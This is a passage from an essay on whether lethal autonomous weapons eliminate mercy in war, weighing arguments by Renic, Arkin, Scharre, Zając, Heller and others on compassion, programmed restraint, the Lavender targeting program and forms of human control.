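Defenders of the argument can reply that counting acts of mercy misses most of what compassion does. Renic argues that mercy grows out of empathy and a habit of examining one's own conduct, both of which also help soldiers obey the law. His example is Australian special forces in Afghanistan, who are accused of kicking a bound man over a cliff and keeping a tally of kills on a barracks door. These men were highly trained and presumably knew that such a killing was a crime. If the allegations are true, Renic writes, they lacked a code of honour. He also cites two Red Cross studies. The earlier one found that fighters who know the rules, or even approve of them, do not reliably follow them. The later one found that a commitment to values such as a "warrior's honor" influences fighters as strongly as the threat of punishment does.

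This is a good reason for armies not to train compassion out of their soldiers, but it is a weaker objection to machines. Honour helps soldiers follow the rules when they are angry and nobody is watching, and a machine that reliably followed the rules would not need it.

Arkin comes close to conceding that feeling restrains people. He worries that drones and other long-range weapons allow "numbed killing", in which soldiers lose sight of the fact that they are killing human beings, and he expects this to make atrocities harder to reduce. His answer is to build restraint into the weapon. In 2023, Renic and Elke Schwarz drew the opposite lesson from killing without feeling. According to Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, they argue that some of the worst episodes in modern history, including genocide and colonial wars, involved systematic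 violence, and that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic. This usefully corrects the assumption that atrocities come mainly from soldiers who lose control. But many lawful military operations are systematic too, so the danger of a system depends mainly on what its designers want it to do and how readily anyone can stop it.

Güneysu's own concern is the people who remain in the army. He draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that people acquire virtues through practice, as they do other skills. He argues that if machines make the decisions to kill, soldiers will stop practising moral judgment and lose it, which is called moral deskilling, and new recruits will be trained to a lower standard. Nigel Biggar replies that soldiers will just have different skills, and Guha and Galliott call the prediction speculative. Güneysu answers that deskilling has followed automation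 in other occupations, such as nursing.

He thinks Gaza offers early signs of it. The Israeli army used a program called Lavender there to mark people as targets, and a source told the journalist Yuval Abraham that officers acted as a "rubber stamp", often spending about 20 seconds checking that each target was male. Güneysu also points to soldiers who mocked the dead and to one who demolished a building as a birthday present for his daughter. Automation is a doubtful explanation for that kind of cruelty. Güneysu mentions other causes, including harsh rules of engagement and the normalisation of violence, and says more research is needed. Lavender was also not an autonomous weapon, since it recommended targets for people to approve. The 20-second checks are awkward for both sides of the debate, because they suggest that people stop exercising judgment when a machine offers them an answer,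 but also show that having a person approve each strike does not guarantee a chance of mercy.

### Orders to kill civilians

Compassion might matter most when it leads soldiers to refuse an unlawful order. The philosopher Duncan Purves and his colleagues argue that a machine that cannot make moral judgments cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it identified as civilian, whoever gave the order. In Arkin's proposed design, the laws of war are stored in the machine's long-term memory, and two people must approve any change to them.

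Soldiers often obey orders to shoot. In a study of Norwegian military cadets who had gone almost without sleep, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller concludes from the number of civilians murdered in wars that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to refuse them. He may be right, but refusals, unlike massacres, often leave no trace, so his comparison will make refusal look rarer than it is. Even among the exhausted cadets, about two in five were unwilling to shoot.

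The machine's refusal would also protect people against a narrower set of dangers. It would stop a vengeful lieutenant from clearing a village, but not a government that wanted the same thing, because the government chooses who holds the two keys, and a dictator could order weapons built without the rule. Soldiers refuse such orders much less reliably than Arkin's machine would, but a dictator still cannot be sure they will obey. The case for machines on this point is therefore strong in armies that already try to follow the law, but weak in the places where most deliberate killing happens.

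### An invented count

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose soldiers encounter 1,000 lawful targets. They spare 20, kill the other 980, and wrongly kill 30 civilians, for a total of 1,010 deaths. Machines in the same encounters kill all 1,000 targets but wrongly kill only 5 civilians, for a total of 1,005 deaths. Because the machines kill 25 fewer civilians, soldiers would cause fewer deaths overall only if they spared more than 25 targets. If they spared 40, they would cause 990 deaths, 15 fewer than the machines.

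Real figures might support either side. No one knows how many lawful targets soldiers spare, and the machines' error rate depends on the weapon and where it is used. A robot that hunts submarines might make far fewer errors than one that patrols a market.

The count also treats every death as equally bad, although civilians, unlike lawful targets, have a right not to be attacked. If a civilian's death counts twice as much as a combatant's, soldiers have to spare more than 50 people to do better than the machines. The count leaves out what the spared men do next, which was Sergeant Chesteron's complaint at Anzio, and the soldiers who would survive because a machine went forward in their place. It gives no weight to the freedom to hold fire, which Leveringhaus values even when nobody uses it. It also assumes that the number of encounters stays the same. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection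 to autonomous weapons is the danger that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war. If that danger is real and the 1,000 encounters become 2,000, the machines in this example make fewer mistakes than the soldiers did but kill 2,010 people, about twice as many.

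## Whether a machine could hold back, and whether a person must decide

In the invented count, the machines killed every lawful target they met. The law does not require this, and engineers could build a weapon that sometimes holds fire when it could lawfully shoot. If the machines spared only 20 of their 1,000 targets, they would cause 985 deaths, fewer than even the soldiers who spared 40. Anyone who values mercy only for the lives it saves should then prefer the machines.

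Many people will object that even if a machine can hold back, its restraint may not count as mercy. Nobody calls a landmine merciful when it fails to explode, though that also spares someone.

### The girl with the goats

Scharre's *Army of None* gives the fullest account of the child lookout whom Zając discussed. Scharre, who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, was a US Army Ranger at the time. In the spring of 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked slowly around the team, glancing at them often. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats, but they later realised that it was a radio and that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The team beat them off, but the gunfire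 brought out the whole village and the soldiers had to abandon the mission.

Afterwards they discussed what to do if it happened again. In Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), the transcript of a talk, Scharre says they considered seizing such a person and searching for a radio. Scharre believes shooting her would have been wrong, though legal because she was taking part in the fighting.

He also said in the talk that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her. That isn't quite right, because a machine that never fired at anyone would also comply. In his book he says more carefully that a machine would have attacked her if its makers had programmed it to kill lawful enemy combatants. The danger therefore comes from that instruction, which people can change.

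The simplest rule would use height. Zając notes that fighters below a certain height are very likely to be children, so a machine might recognise them more easily than other people who deserve special treatment. A rule against firing at anyone shorter than, say, 1.3 metres would have saved the girl whether or not the machine detected her radio. It might not have saved the boy of about thirteen whom the marine shot in Afghanistan. Zając suggests that armies could adopt stricter rules of engagement wherever they expect to meet children or people forced to fight.

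Such rules could protect many people besides children. An order to fire only at people who are attacking someone would have protected all of Walzer's naked soldiers. But it would also protect every enemy who was asleep, eating or carrying ammunition, and few armies would accept that. A narrower rule would give up less military advantage, but its author would have to foresee the details that matter. Orwell held his fire, without anyone telling him to, partly because the man he saw was holding up his trousers, and nobody would think to write an exception for that.

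Enemies would also imitate whatever made the machines hold fire. If machines never shot at children, commanders who already used children as lookouts would have a reason to use more of them and give them more dangerous work. If the machines identified children by height, adults could crawl to pass as children. Enemies can exploit soldiers' mercy in the same way, but soldiers differ from one another and become suspicious. An army might install the same rule in thousands of machines, and an enemy who discovered how to trick one could use the trick against all of them.

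Machines have an advantage in taking prisoners because they can take risks that would be too much to ask of a soldier. Zając adds that they could use non-lethal weapons. This changes Human Rights Watch's main example, in which the child points the gun at a robot. The robot can let the child shoot, and the army may lose some equipment. But this works only if no soldiers are nearby and the machine can take prisoners. A drone, for example, can leave a child alone but can't take the gun away. The army must also be willing to lose an expensive machine to save an enemy's life.

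### A duty to spare the helpless

Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that soldiers who are helpless against a machine may already be hors de combat, which would make sparing them a legal duty. They rely on Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Besides those who surrender or are badly hurt, it protects anyone who is "in the power of an adverse Party", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, a defenceless enemy is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms.

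Umbrello and Wood think the word "defenceless" covers too many people, since armies lawfully bomb soldiers who have no defence against aircraft. They ask instead whether the enemy is powerless to do any harm. In their example from the 1991 Gulf War, a column of tanks meets Iraqi infantry in the open desert. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot hurt a tank, and no visible means of calling for support. The tank crews may pass them by, disarm them or capture them, but may not simply kill them. If friendly infantry are travelling with the tanks, the Iraqis are even more outmatched, but they are lawful targets because they can kill someone.

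The same reasoning applies to an autonomous drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader. If it passes over a company of armed fighters who are isolated in the hills and cannot harm it, it should leave them alone, but it may attack them if it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs who run into them.

On this view, a machine may lawfully kill fewer of its enemies the more it outclasses them. A lone armoured robot, for example, would have to spare a man in his bath. But Scharre's girl would still depend on mercy, because she could use her radio to call fighters to attack the team.

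The proposal is hard to apply. The company in the hills might attack a village the next day, and Umbrello and Wood accept that fighters who can harm others may still be in combat. So the drone would need much more information than whether anyone could shoot it down. They also admit they have no direct answer to the case of a train carrying tanks and their crews to the front, which an army may lawfully attack even if the crews cannot fight back. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about the Iraqis in the desert.

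Wood, one of the two authors, has since defended a narrower reading of the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood 2026) argues that an enemy is defenceless only if he is already detained or incapacitated. Otherwise he can choose to go on fighting, however much firepower he faces, even if he is certain to die. On this reading the Iraqis remain lawful targets, and sparing them is mercy after all. This fits better with how armies have long used aircraft and artillery. An army could still adopt the broader test voluntarily, as a rule of engagement.

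### Acting for the right reasons

Even if a machine did spare the girl, it would not do so for the right reasons, because a machine cannot act for reasons at all, as Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015. As Zając explains their argument, they compare the machine to a soldier who is a known sociopath. He follows every rule of war, and his commanders are sure he always will, but he has no moral motives. The three think it would be morally problematic to send either him or the machine into combat, though they accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection.

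Zając doubts that people can set aside what they know about real sociopaths, who would probably do something terrible sooner or later. A machine might provide the certainty that the example requires. He adds that the sociopath's replacement might be an idealist, whose life and character the war would put at risk. Most soldiers would fail the test too, since many fight for adventure, comradeship or a living. If the sociopath is fighting lawfully for a just cause, Zając says, the only advice left is to carry on and "just feel differently about it".

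This reply works well for killing but less well for mercy. Purves and his colleagues also argued that some acts, such as giving someone flowers, get their worth mainly from the motive. Zając answers that defending a country from invasion is not that kind of act. Sparing a man in his bath is somewhere in between. He gets to live, which is worth a great deal to him whatever the motive. But part of what people admire in Orwell is that he saw the man as a fellow human being, and a machine that measures height doesn't see anyone that way.

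However, the people who gave the machine its rule may have shown mercy. A commander who orders machines to spare children out of pity has shown mercy in advance to people he will never see. Zając similarly says that commanders could still show mercy by changing the rules of engagement. This kind of mercy can protect many people at once, but it cannot cover situations the commander did not foresee.

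### Machines without a list of rules

Purves and his colleagues had in mind a machine whose behaviour follows entirely from its programmed rules. Developers instead train many current systems on examples, and these systems can respond to situations that nobody anticipated. A large language model, for instance, learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Given a description of a soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers, it can produce the considerations that stopped Orwell from shooting, even though nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

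The model might still shoot if it controlled a weapon. A fair test would give it pairs of cases with the same orders and the same lawful target, such as a messenger who is fully dressed in one case and half-dressed in the other, and count how often it held fire. The test would also need to use blurred video like a weapon might have, because a written story already picks out the detail that matters. A model that passed would at least show that machines can spare people in situations no programmer had anticipated. Philosophers could still dispute whether it had acted for a reason or only imitated people who do.

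Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything. He regards a weapon as an instrument of the people who built and used it, even when its developers could not have foreseen what it would do. This is a sensible way to assign blame but less convincing as an account of mercy, because a commander who had no idea that the machine would spare a particular man can hardly take credit for sparing him.

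### A weapon that holds fire at random

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine programmed to hold back would weaken their case, mainly by reducing their worry that machines would attack everyone the law allows. They are less sure how it would affect their argument about choice, since programming would still govern the restraint. They see few signs that states plan to build such a machine, and they warn that one designed to imitate people might also imitate human fear and vengefulness.

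Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about choice depends on the idea that a human soldier leaves the outcome open. A weapon that identified a lawful target and then held fire at random one time in fifty would also leave the outcome open. Its target would have the same chance of being spared as if he faced a soldier who spares one enemy in fifty on a whim, and they accept mercy shown on a whim. Enemies could not exploit the weapon's restraint, because no behavior they could imitate would trigger it.

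Yet the weapon restores very little of what the argument from mercy says is lost, because it would be as likely to spare a man firing a machine gun as a man in his bath. Jünger's enemy would not have improved his chances by holding up the photograph of his family.

Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that they care about human choice and that a random number is not a choice. But they would then need to explain why a person's whim is better than a machine's random number. The best explanation is that a person can notice the photograph and be sorry for the man, even if he often isn't. That explanation relies on compassion, which they preferred not to do. Otherwise they are left with Leveringhaus's view that the freedom matters for the person holding the weapon, whatever he does with it.

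### What the operator needs

If mercy requires someone who can respond to the particular person, the obvious remedy is human control over each attack. Heller quotes three conditions for such control, set out in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against these weapons. The operator must fully understand the situation around the target and be able to react to changes, must have enough time to deliberate, and must be able to stop the attack quickly.

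Those conditions are mainly about keeping attacks lawful, and mercy requires somewhat more. An operator may learn from a symbol on a map that the target is a combatant, but he can't notice that the man is lost or half-dressed without seeing him. A button that stops the attack is also of little use if the operator faces a court martial for pressing it to save a lawful target. An army that wanted to preserve mercy would have to let operators decline a lawful attack without punishment, at least when sparing the target did not endanger anyone else.

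Shany and Shereshevsky require only that the operator have a formal power to refuse, even if he is under heavy pressure to do as the machine recommends. After all, the law holds soldiers responsible for crimes they commit under pressure. They also point out that an operator can trust a machine's judgment that someone is a lawful target and still decide for himself whether to kill that person, so accurate machines need not leave less room for mercy. But an operator who spends 20 seconds on each target, as officers reportedly did with Lavender, will rarely use his power to refuse, so it will save hardly anyone even though it keeps the outcome open in principle.

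### Deciding before the battle

Heller thinks real-time control is a poor way even to enforce the law. He cites studies in which people trusted automated systems too readily, and neither expertise nor warnings prevented this. The more reliable the system was, the less they questioned it. Operators can also trust a machine too little, as when the crew of the Vincennes ignored information from their own combat system that the Iranian airliner was climbing. People are bad at watching screens for long periods, and they make mistakes when they suddenly have to switch from watching to making a difficult decision. Heller expects faster weapons and swarms to make real-time control impossible.

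He prefers what M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under this approach, before the fighting starts, people choose a lawful target or type of target and confirm that the weapon can carry out the attack at least as well as soldiers could. They have time to think, away from the noise and fear of battle.

This is a strong proposal for making weapons comply with the law. It could even preserve some restraint, because calm people are well placed to decide that no machine should fire at children. But they can spare only types of people, because they finish their work before Lussu's officer lights his cigarette, and nobody is there to notice when he does. Certification would also be hardest for the flexible systems that might notice him, since testers cannot test every situation in which such a system might shoot or hold fire.

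Heller's objections to real-time control are also weakest where mercy is most likely. Operators struggle most in fast fights against missiles or aircraft, when they usually cannot see the people they might kill. Lussu had time to think about the cigarette and consult his corporal. A weapon watching one man on a hillside can often wait for a person to look at him too. Swarms that attack infantry are the difficult exception, because people would be visible but the attack might be too fast for any operator.

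### A ban or a duty of control

The argument from mercy doesn't support a total ban. Weapons that shoot down missiles remove no mercy from war, and those that hunt submarines remove very little. A ban on weapons aimed at people fits the argument better, but still imperfectly. It could rule out a sentry gun whose operator sees each person clearly and has a minute to call off the attack. It could also allow a weapon that destroys trucks without anyone looking at the drivers.

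The argument most directly supports a duty of human control over attacks in which an operator could see the people and decide to spare them. In practice, this duty would rule out most fully autonomous attacks on infantry, so it would overlap heavily with a ban on weapons aimed at people. But the duty would apply to how an army uses a weapon, so the same drone might be acceptable over the open sea but not over a village. Wood thinks the law on distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets also applies to how weapons are used.

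Even Zając, who rejects a ban, wants soldiers accompanying autonomous weapons to be able to switch off the autonomous mode when they meet a child like the one Scharre saw and the machine's rules are too simple for the situation.
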